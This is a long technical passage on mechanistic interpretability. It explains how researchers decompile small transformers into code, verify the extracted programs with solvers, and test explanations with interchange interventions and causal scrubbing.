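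Training makes small adjustments, so it can't jump from one discrete choice to another. Each choice instead starts as a mixture of all the options. Lowering a setting called the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training gradually concentrates the mixture on a single option.

To extract a program, the researchers test whether each head follows one of two patterns: looking back a fixed number of positions, or picking the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. They use symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP. Then they work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its definition until only the inputs remain. One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and its code contains these lines:

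```
V3 = ((V1 - 0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

V0 is the current bit, and V1 and V2 are copies of the previous bit. Few readers would recognise the rule in this form. Multiplying out and rounding gives V0 + V1 − 2·V0·V1, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

The architecture also affects which procedure a network learns for the same function. To find the larger of the last two numbers, a network with MLPs computed x(t−1) + ReLU(x(t) − x(t−1)), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Without MLPs, the network learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

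The extracted programs got every test answer right on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their errors were small on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. On a physics task called magnetic, accuracy was 2%. Most of the tasks came from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues left out those whose rules don't fit a short formula, such as recognising palindromes.

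These networks had only one or two layers and worked on sequences of ten items. A head that copies a single number can't average over a whole sequence, as the D-RASP program for the most-frequent-character task does. The researchers could recover a program for a running average only after they allowed soft attention again. Without it, a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence grows. Limiting MLPs to two inputs also prevented them from learning whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s, which three-input MLPs did learn. Giving the network more parts than it needs makes the code longer. A four-layer network that added two numbers produced 78 lines, which fell to 22 when the researchers penalised unnecessary output weights.

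### Programs that imitate attention heads

Both of these methods need networks far smaller than a language model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work with language models of up to about three billion parameters by describing one attention head at a time. They record where a head attends while the model processes short children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. They then give a summary of these records to another language model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, and ask it for a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention. After scoring the function, they show the model the function's best and worst predictions and ask for one revision. All the programs together cost about $150.

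The score is the overlap between the head's attention shares A and the program's predicted shares Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to one token and 0.3 to another, and the program predicts 1 and 0 respectively. The overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. Since the shares at each position add up to one, an overlap of 70% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

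According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 1,000 programs reproduce the attention patterns of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B with a median overlap as high as 70%. The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. In the main text, there are 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models. The mean overlap for GPT-2 is 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix. The programs fit the fourth model, BERT, much less well, perhaps because its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

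For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. Many programs are probably generic enough to fit many heads. For instance, a large share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token, so a program that always attends to that token will score well on all of them.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by replacing the real attention in running models with the programs' predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best fits, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. However, deleting the heads did almost as little damage to accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. For those heads, accuracy on these questions can't be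 used to tell a good program from no program. Perplexity is a more sensitive test, and in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised it less than deleting them at every level tested.

Even a program that perfectly imitated a head's attention pattern would explain only part of the head's computation, because the original weights still determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The program also receives the sentence itself and can call spaCy, a library that analyses grammar, whereas the head receives only the activations from earlier layers. The program could therefore find a verb's subject by parsing the sentence, while the head uses a cruder cue that works in simple stories. In the maximum-finding network, the rule "attend mostly to the largest number" would score well as an imitation without showing how the head compares numbers, which an auditor could learn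 from the head's weights.

### A network trained to decompile other networks

A neural network might learn to read weights that people find hard to read. Training one requires many examples of weights paired with the programs they carry out, and hardly any such pairs exist for ordinary trained networks. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) created pairs by generating about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and using Tracr to compile each one into transformer weights. They then trained a larger transformer, based on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, to translate the weights back into code, treating each weight matrix like a word in a sentence.

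On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the original code exactly in 26% of cases, and in 73% it produced a program that computed the same function. Because the original program is known, one can compare procedures as well as outputs. The 26% is a lower limit on how often the decompiler recovered the procedure, because some differences in code are trivial. In one example, the original took the absolute value of a count and the decompiled version replaced negative values with zero, but neither operation changes a count, which is never negative. Other decompiled programs may have reached the same outputs as the originals by different steps. Different programs with the same outputs are common in this dataset. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% were exact duplicates.

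This success may not carry over to trained networks. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in orderly patterns, while training produces dense matrices with no obvious structure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's transformers use only hard attention, in which a head picks out positions instead of spreading its attention unevenly. A decompiler trained on compiled weights has therefore had no examples of a head like the one in the maximum-finding network. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training decompilers on compressed Tracr networks, whose weights are partly learned.

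The decompiler's size is another obstacle. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and at that ratio a decompiler for a large language model would be too big to build. The researchers also acknowledge that a person can need several minutes to understand even one of these short programs.

### Agents that read and write weights

General-purpose language models can now read some weights without special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a good human researcher could do the same. The network's inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving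 objects" for each square of the grid, and Goedecke shows that a heat map made with three lines of Python makes several of the games easy to recognise. Identifying the game also doesn't explain how the network chooses a move.

Takehi and colleagues' work on a language model is more relevant to an audit. Astra traced Qwen3.5-0.8B's tendency to get stuck in repetitive reasoning to a particular set of weights, and changed 0.016% of the model's weights to correct it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration of the result, describes the edit as subtracting one direction from 131,072 weights in two layers. The edit lowered the share of runs that hit the length limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the loops, but it explains only one fault in how the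 model does mathematics. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the researchers with releasing complete logs but finds their eight experiments uneven, since some cover thousands of trials and others rely on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) have agents write whole networks. The agent sets every weight of a small transformer in Python code, sees how accurate the network is, and revises the code 30 to 50 times. It may not train the network and is told to prefer weights that people can understand. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 unseen examples in all 26 runs, which covered 13 algorithmic tasks. The smallest networks with perfect scores during the search had a median size of 166 parameters.

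One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by a version of Euclid's algorithm. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from 12 and 8, this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), which no longer changes, so the answer is 4. The network repeats the step 1,000 times, and a reader who knows this can calculate which inputs it handles. The slowest pairs of numbers up to 999, such as 999 and 1, need exactly 1,000 steps. For 2,000 and 1, the network would get only as far as (1000, 1). The tests could not have revealed this limit because their numbers had at most three digits.

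To test whether the networks are understandable, Mehta and colleagues had an agent describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session of the agent rebuild the network from the description. Every rebuilt network for an algorithmic task scored 100%, but this is weak evidence because the agent can solve these tasks without a description. The sizes of the rebuilt networks are better evidence. On average, they had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without the description had 2,043 times as many.

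The method works less well for tasks with no known algorithm to write down. The networks for language tasks have around 190,000 parameters. The one that judges whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a crude rule for words like "not". Another, for recognising paraphrases, did worse than always giving the most common answer.

### Reading a network afterwards or building a readable one

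The main advantage of translating a network after training is that the program describes the network people actually use. If the translation fails, though, the auditor has nothing to check. A network built to be readable avoids this risk, but what the auditor learns about it doesn't transfer to the network already in use. A readable network can also be wrong. The readable counting network that Lee and colleagues examined miscounted seven copies of the number 4.

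Readability may also limit what a large network can do. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, points out that a list of d activations has only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. A language model can therefore represent far more concepts than it has activations if the concepts overlap slightly. It would lose this capacity if every direction had a single meaning. Yang proposes making a model readable only at certain checkpoints, where people can inspect and change its intermediate results. The steps between checkpoints would remain opaque, so an audit could establish the results at each checkpoint but not how the model computed them. Nobody has yet built such a model with the range of today's language models, and Yang lists several unsolved problems in doing so.

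Another compromise is to start with a readable network and train it a little. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) sets the initial weights of an image classifier to carry out a known algorithm for measuring textures. The researchers limit the total distance the weights may move during training, because ordinary training could leave them with no clear relation to the algorithm. They expect the trained network to keep roughly the original interpretation. However, a small change in the right weights can have a large effect, as the edit to Qwen shows, so an auditor would still need to test whether the algorithm's steps had survived the training.

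The table compares the main options, including D-RASP.

| Method | Read afterwards or built readable | Kind of network | Target language | Evidence of a match | Largest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-RASP decompilation | Afterwards | Small GPT-2-style transformers | D-RASP | Same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs after pruning | Four layers, 16.2 million lines before pruning |
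| MIPS | Afterwards, on networks trained to be as small as possible | Recurrent networks | Python | Every test answer correct on 32 of 62 tasks | States of up to 81 numbers in the benchmark, not all translated |
| Discrete Transformer | Built readable | Transformers with discrete choices | Python | Every test answer correct on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Two layers in the main tests, four in additional ones |
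| Programs for attention heads | Afterwards | Language models | Python | Median overlap of up to 70% with real attention, plus replacement tests | Llama-3B, with 672 heads |
| Trained decompiler | Afterwards | Transformers compiled by Tracr | RASP | Same function in 73% of cases, identical code in 26% | Programs of 12 lines |
| Weights written by agents | Built readable | Small transformers | Python code that sets the weights | All 13 algorithmic networks rebuilt from 200-word descriptions | About 190,000 parameters, on language tasks |

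## Checking the extracted program as code

An auditor can check an extracted program as they would ordinary code, using tests, review and solvers. Lee and colleagues applied all three to Transformer Programs, the earlier design on which the Discrete Transformer builds. They found errors that a random test would probably have missed. They also found that the program may behave very differently from the network it came from, which checking the code cannot reveal.

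### How a Transformer Program becomes Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer architecture in which every part corresponds to a few lines of code. Its residual stream keeps a separate slot for each named variable. The token and its position have slots from the start, and each attention head or MLP writes its result to a new one.

A categorical head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A learned table assigns a single key to each query. For example, it might pair query position 5 with key position 4. The head copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from the start marker if nothing matches. A numerical head instead adds up numbers from all matching positions, so it can count. Each MLP reads two variables and returns one, so a person can write it out as a lookup table. If both variables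 have eight possible values, the table has 64 entries. A classifier then multiplies the variables by decimal weights to score each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score.

During training, each of these choices is a mixture of options, and lowering the temperature gradually concentrates it on one, as in the Discrete Transformer. After training, the researchers keep the most probable option for each choice and translate the result into Python by fixed rules. Friedman and colleagues describe the program as functionally identical to the transformer, but this applies only after the transformer's choices have become discrete.

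The programs can be long and strange. One that sorts lists of up to eight tokens takes about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. It relies on a set of clues. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling the first places in the sorted list and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues traced some of these clues with a standard Python debugger. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Learning Transformer Programs even better* and found the code too difficult to follow at scale.

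### Correct tokens and correct answers

Friedman and colleagues tested their algorithmic programs on 2,000 inputs per task and reported the share of correct output tokens. Lee and colleagues trained 240 models for each of nine tasks and also measured how often the whole answer was right. These are some of the results for the best model on each task:

| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
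| --- | --- | --- |
| Histogram (how often each value occurs) | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition, with letters marking each digit's place | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The addition network looks mediocre by the first measure and useless by the second, partly because many of the tokens are trivial. For 19 + 22, the answer 41 takes up two of the five scored positions, and the other three contain filler. A network that produced only filler would get 60% of the tokens right.

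The tests can also be wrong. Before training, Lee and colleagues corrected two mistakes in the code that generated the addition problems. One turned a whole answer into a single token, and the other limited the second number to one digit. They later raised the share of correct sums to 76.30%, mainly by changing the mix of training examples and enlarging the network, but the resulting program still answered 31 for 19 + 22, apparently because it failed to carry the 1.

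### Seven copies of the number 4

The histogram task takes a list of one to seven values, each from 0 to 5, and replaces each value with the number of times it appears in the list, so the correct answer for 1, 5, 1, 2 is 2, 1, 2, 1. The program with the perfect test score answered six instead of seven when given seven copies of 4. Oosterlaar and colleagues had also reached 100% in sampled tests, but Z3 found this failure by searching for failures directly.

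The relevant part of the program, in simplified form, is short:

```
1. matches = select(query = token, key = token, where key = query)
2. count   = number of matches
3. scores  = classifier weights applied to count and other variables
4. output  = whichever of the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 scores highest
```

Line 4 shows that the label for seven is missing. The program takes its labels from the answers in the training data. Only 6 of the 279,936 possible lists of seven values repeat a single value throughout, so a random training set of 20,000 lists would usually contain none of them. The wrong answer alone could not have revealed the cause, because a program that miscounted would have given the same output.

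A second network, tested on all 335,922 lists, failed on 42. Six of these were the lists of seven identical values. In the other 36, one value occurred exactly six times, so the missing label doesn't explain them. The network correctly handled 180 other lists with a count of six, and made no mistakes on lists with smaller counts.

A random test would probably have missed all 42 failures. For a uniform sample of 2,000 lists, the chance of this is

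(1 − 42/335,922)<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.78

or 78%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, a tester would need about 24,000 lists. However, a good tester also tries extreme cases on purpose, and a list of identical values is an obvious one.

The researchers removed these failures by retraining with about 45% of the training lists built to contain large counts. The code of one of the five retrained networks shows that it gets from its count to its answer indirectly. When the input is seven copies of 4, the count of seven adds 8.8 points to the score for the answer six and subtracts 7.0 from the score for seven. Another step adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, which adds 102.8 points to six and 192.6 to seven. After all the other contributions, the score is 67.8 for seven and 54.4 for six, so the network answers seven. The network is correct on its whole domain,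 but most programmers would not write the procedure this way.

The same remedy made sorting worse. The best sorting program had also scored 100% on its sample, yet it sorted six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Five networks trained on ordinary samples failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible lists. Adding many lists with repeated values fixed the lists of six identical values but raised the average to about 48 failures. About 30 training runs with different mixtures produced one network that made no errors. The test covered every list in the domain, so that network does sort them all, whereas a perfect score on a sample would be suspicious after choosing the best of 30 runs. The other four networks trained on the same mixture still make errors.

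### Solvers and specifications

Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that rebuilds the discrete network from its weights and translates it into formulas for Z3. For each input length, Z3 searches for an input that produces an answer the specification forbids. If the Python code gives a correct answer for an input Z3 finds, the counterexample is spurious, so the researchers exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If they run out of time or attempts, the result for that length is inconclusive.

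The search slows quickly as inputs get longer. The double histogram task requires the program to report how many distinct values occur equally often. Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on lists of six values and had not finished checking lists of seven after eight hours. The researchers ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven values and found no errors. A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run. For example, there are more than a billion strings of 15 brackets of two types, and Z3 found one that the bracket-matching program classified incorrectly.

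Lee and colleagues' method checks each string length separately, so it can never cover all lengths. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this limit for C-RASP, the RASP dialect that works by counting. It translates a program into Lustre, a language for systems that process an endless stream of inputs. Each count becomes a variable that either stays the same or goes up by one at each step. A tool called Kind 2 can then prove properties of the program for strings of any length.

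For 15 of 18 formal languages, Jiang and colleagues automatically found a C-RASP program and proved it equivalent to a reference program within their time limit. Their method can't always succeed, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all C-RASP programs. It also searches for programs that fit examples, without using a trained network. A similar check might still work on programs decompiled from some networks, since Huang and colleagues proved that a restricted class of D-RASP programs computes the same functions as C-RASP.

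A proof establishes only what its specification states. For frequency ranking, which lists the distinct values from most to least common, the specification given to Z3 omitted the rule for ties, so a program that always put tied values in the wrong order could have passed.

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, measured how much harm an incomplete specification can do. They trained small networks to apply rules to graphs, such as making every one-way link two-way, and stopped training when a checker found no fault. One checker tested only a few general properties of the correct rule. A rule that gives the same answer for every input also has them. When the researchers fed this checker's counterexamples back into training, it accepted all 20 networks, but 12 of them computed the wrong rule.

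### A correct count and a wrong ranking

In frequency ranking, values with equal counts go in order of first appearance. The correct answer for 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 is therefore 4, 3, 1. The best program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second place in this answer back through the code and found a step that had correctly counted four 4s. They then separated that step's contribution to the classifier's scores from all the others:

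| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the answer 3 would be slightly ahead. But for each 4 in the list, the classifier subtracts about 2.15 points from the answer 3 and only about 0.36 from the answer 4. The program counts correctly but uses the count incorrectly, so a reviewer who checked only the counting step would have found nothing wrong.

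The researchers also examined a larger program trained on more data, including many examples of ties. Its whole-answer accuracy rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, although the test data had also changed. On the same list, this program returned 4, 1, 1. It correctly counted two 3s, but the classifier then subtracted 8.1 points from the answer 3 and added 2.1 to the answer 1. The answer 1 scored highest, with 13.771 points to 13.766 for the answer 4, so a tiny change in the weights could have produced a different wrong answer.

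Each of these score tables explains a single error, and only partly. "Everything else" combines many positive and negative contributions, and one of them might have been just as decisive. The count also feeds into later steps, so deleting it from the program could have a different effect from deleting its row in the table. Each program has 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could follow the code for particular inputs but did not work out how either program ranks values in general.

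A short program for the task does not seem easy to build from these parts. The researchers wrote a program by hand with only two layers, but it needs a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N<sup>V</sup>, where N is the input length and V is the number of possible values. For N = 8 and V = 6, N<sup>V</sup> is about 262,000. They don't claim that their construction is the smallest possible.

### The gap between network and program

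The checks so far apply to the extracted program or to the discrete network it comes from. But for most of training, the network's choices are still mixtures. In one addition run, Lee and colleagues saved this soft network after 71 passes through the training data, when it got 90.50% of answers completely right. The program they extracted from the same weights got 14.16%. They scored the program on the answer without the filler, which should if anything have made the test easier.

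Suppose a head in the soft network reads a blend of 60% of one variable and 40% of another. Extraction makes the head read only the first variable. The later layers have adapted to the blend, so they now receive inputs they were not trained on. On the researchers' default schedule, the temperature at that point would have been about 1.3, far above its final value of 0.01, so many choices were probably unsettled.

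Training for longer makes the soft network more like the program, but accuracy can fall during that training. The same addition run ended at 56.12% accuracy. On the double histogram task, all five networks passed 99.89% while they were soft, but their final accuracies were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

Verifying the program therefore establishes nothing about the soft network. This doesn't matter if a developer deploys the program, since the program is then the system that needs checking. A developer who keeps the soft network because it is more accurate would also need to know how often it agrees with the program. For D-RASP programs, match accuracy measures this.

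The same problem arises in logic gate networks, in which each unit learns to act as one of the 16 possible logic gates with two inputs, such as AND. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) calls it the discretization gap. In networks that classify small photographs, making the gates discrete lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The researchers reduced this gap by 98% with two changes to training. They added random noise to the choice of gates, and they ran the network with a single gate per unit, using mixtures only to work out how to adjust the weights. Transformer Programs already train with the same kind of noise, so the second change would be worth trying on them too.

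Waiting until every gate choice looks settled is not a reliable solution. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proved that picking the most probable gate for each unit can give a bad discrete network, even when the soft network is the best possible and each of those probabilities is arbitrarily close to 1. The proof uses networks with more and more units, in which the small probabilities left on other gates could add up. In Gerlach's experiments on trained networks, how settled a gate was had little to do with how much making it discrete changed the network's error.

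A proof can show that a network and its extracted program always agree. Hara and Watanabe accept a network in their main experiment only after proving that a formula extracted from the discrete network gives the same output as the network on every permitted input, and that the formula is equivalent to the intended rule. One network learned to recognise whether a person in a family tree has a father. Its final score is always between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for people without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for people with one, however large the family is. A positive score means yes, so the formula "there is someone who is this person's father" always matches the network's answer.

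Of 140 training attempts, 96 produced a network that passed both proofs. Two of the others made no errors on the validation or test data, but their formulas revealed a mistake. These networks had to recognise points in a graph with a certain number of outgoing links, but both formulas also required the graph to contain a point that was not red, so the networks fail on graphs in which every point is red. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover the rounding errors of a real computer.

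Researchers may have to change a larger network before a solver can verify it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Small circuits extracted from the model were often almost, but not exactly, right on new prompts. Somani therefore removed layer normalization, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted the weights that carry those programs' results to the rest of the network. A solver then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in the stated domain. Somani notes that the proof applies to this rebuilt circuit and not to the unmodified model.

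## Testing whether the network takes the same steps

Hara and Watanabe's proofs cover a network's answers but not the steps that lead to them. To test those steps, an auditor changes something inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

### Swapping intermediate results

The most common test is the interchange intervention, which copies an intermediate result from one run of the network into another. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used it on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. One program for this task adds the first two numbers before the third:

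```
P = X + Y
output = P + Z
```

Suppose an auditor thinks that a certain group of activations represents P. They run the network on 5 + 1 + 9, the source input, and record those activations. They then run it on 2 + 3 + 4, the base input, and overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones. Doing the same in the program sets P to 6 and leaves Z at 4, so the program outputs 10. If the network also outputs 10, the explanation passes this trial. An output of 9 would suggest that the activations don't affect the output, and 15 would suggest that they hold the sum of all three numbers. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because the activations could hold either X alone (5 + 3 + 4) or Y + Z (2 + 1 + 9).

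A wrong explanation can pass a single trial by luck, so researchers use many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the program give the same answer after the swap. In the table, the auditor thinks the activations hold X + Y, but they really hold only X:

| Base | Source | Program's answer after the swap | Network's answer after the swap | Same? |
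| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 5 + 1 + 9 | 10 | 12 | No |
| 2 + 3 + 4 | 6 + 3 + 1 | 13 | 13 | Yes |
| 1 + 1 + 5 | 2 + 8 + 3 | 15 | 8 | No |
| 7 + 2 + 1 | 4 + 4 + 4 | 9 | 7 | No |

The accuracy here is 25%. Over all possible pairs it would be 10%, because this explanation passes only when both inputs have the same Y. On a yes-or-no task, a wrong explanation can easily score 50%, so an auditor needs to know what score to expect by chance.

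If the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap, researchers call it a causal abstraction of the network. Programs usually fall short of this. Pîslar and colleagues found that GPT-2 small kept X, Y and Z separate in the first four of its 12 layers and had added all three by layer 11. No partial sum scored perfectly in the layers between. X + Y did best, probably because the network has access to X when it processes Y, but not yet to Z. The researchers concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, so they combined several programs into one that uses different steps for different inputs and leaves some inputs unexplained. An auditor can then choose between explaining more inputs and explaining fewer inputs more accurately.

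One explanation, that some group of activations determines the whole sum, scored perfectly in every layer. This included the early layers, where the network had not yet added anything, because the group was large enough to carry everything the later layers needed. The order of addition therefore can't be inferred from this score.

### Variables spread over several activations

A network may store a variable as a combination of many activations, so that no single neuron represents it. Suppose a network stores P in two neurons, a and b, as 0.6a + 0.8b, and uses 0.8a − 0.6b for something else. On the base input a = 3 and b = 4, so P is 5. On the source input a = 10 and b = 0, so P is 6. Copying only a into the base run would set P to 9.2, which is wrong for both inputs. Copying both neurons would set P correctly but would also change the other quantity from 0 to 8. The solution is to move the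 activations only in the direction that represents P:

(3, 4) + (6 − 5) · (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8)

Now P is 0.6 · 3.6 + 0.8 · 4.8 = 6, and the other quantity is still 0. For several directions at once, the rule is

h<sub>new</sub> = h<sub>base</sub> + Rᵀ(R h<sub>source</sub> − R h<sub>base</sub>)

where h is the list of activations and each row of R is one direction.

Distributed alignment search finds these directions automatically. The auditor chooses a program, a layer and the number of directions. The search then adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after the swaps match the program's as often as possible. For GPT-2 small, Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 directions and got similar results.

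R is part of the alignment map. Because the search chooses the map that makes the explanation look best, an auditor should measure accuracy on input pairs the search did not use.

### Testing what an explanation leaves out

Interchange interventions test the activations that an explanation includes. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests whether the rest of the network is as irrelevant as the explanation implies. It replaces every activation that the explanation allows it to replace. If some activations represent X + Y, for example, it can replace their values for 2 + 3 + 4 with their values for 4 + 1 + 9, since X + Y is 5 in both. It can replace activations that the explanation leaves out with values from any input. If the explanation is right, the network still outputs 9.

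The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after scrubbing. Suppose the network's loss, a measure of its errors, is normally 0.1 and rises to 2.1 when its answers are unrelated to the input. If the loss after scrubbing is 0.5, the score is (2.1 − 0.5) / (2.1 − 0.1), or 80%. An explanation can score well by allowing very few replacements, so auditors also have to consider how much it simplifies the network. Like match accuracy, the score is an average, so it can be high even when the explanation fails badly on a few inputs.

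In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) state such requirements as axioms, which an explanation must satisfy on all but a small share of inputs. They applied the axioms to a transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true and false values makes a formula true. For example, setting x1 to true makes the formula "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" true. The paper's 2024 version describes a two-layer network trained on 1.2 million formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

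According to Palumbo and colleagues, the network first works out which clauses the formula contains and then tries the possible assignments of true and false. With five variables, there are only 32 assignments. The textbook algorithm instead follows chains of implications between clauses, so an auditor who started from it would have tested the wrong program.

Four of the axioms check an explanation in two ways, each applied both to single steps and to everything the program has done so far:

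| | One step | All steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the network's activations | Starting from variables read off the network, the program's next step gives the variables that the network has next | Starting from the input, the program gives the same variables as the network |
| Replacing the network's activations | The network's answer stays the same if the program carries out this step for it | The network's answer stays the same if the program carries out every step up to this point |

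Checking each step separately shows where an explanation goes wrong, and checking the steps together up to a given point shows how errors build up. If each of ten steps is right on 99% of inputs and the errors are independent, the whole program is right on only about 90% of inputs.

The replacement checks convert the program's variables back into activations, which discards everything the explanation leaves out. If the answer stays the same, the variables in the explanation were enough to produce it. But a 2-SAT answer is only yes or no, and half of the 200,000 formulas the researchers set aside for analysis were satisfiable, so a bad replacement could often leave the answer unchanged by chance. Comparing intermediate variables is a stricter test because they can take many more values.

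### Networks with known answers

Researchers test these methods on networks whose procedure they already know. Tracr provides such networks, but their compiled weights are unrealistically tidy. Gupta and colleagues therefore created InterpBench in 2024, a collection of networks each trained to follow a chosen program. The training rewards a network when interchange interventions have the effect that the program predicts, and penalises it when parts outside the intended circuit affect the answer. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

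*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used this training technique to test a method for deciding whether two networks share a procedure without first identifying that procedure. The networks' task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and trained 100 networks for each program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

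The method makes variants of each network that should follow the same procedure as the original, then checks whether activations differ more between the two networks than between a network and its variant. If they don't, the score is close to 1. Networks with the same program scored high. Networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method could therefore distinguish the programs and detect that some were more alike than others.

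MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, mostly uses language models that were not designed to follow a known program. It scores methods for finding circuits separately from methods for finding variables. Distributed alignment search was the best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split activations into many features without a target variable, did no better than individual neurons.

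A good result on a benchmark may not carry over to a new task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that EAP-IG had the best average score at finding circuits on the MIB benchmark. EAP-IG estimates how important each connection is, while an older method, ACDC, removes connections one by one and measures the effect. On a copying task with Pythia language models, circuits from ACDC kept 79–99% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG kept 2–15%.

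Even when a network's program is known, other explanations may pass the same tests. Finding the known program shows that a method can succeed, but not that it would reject the other explanations.

### One small network, tens of thousands of explanations

Interventions once failed to expose a wrong explanation of how networks multiply elements of a mathematical group. To find out how many explanations can pass such tests, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

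The researchers first removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

A circuit from a similar network illustrates how one neuron can have several readings. Neuron A is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and neuron B is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer receives A and B, and two of its possible readings are "A or B" and simply "A":

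| Inputs | A | B | "A or B" | "A" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings would differ only if A were 0 and B were 1, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could create this combination by taking A from a run on (1, 1) and B from a run on (0, 0). Some of the 45,543 readings might therefore fail an interchange test.

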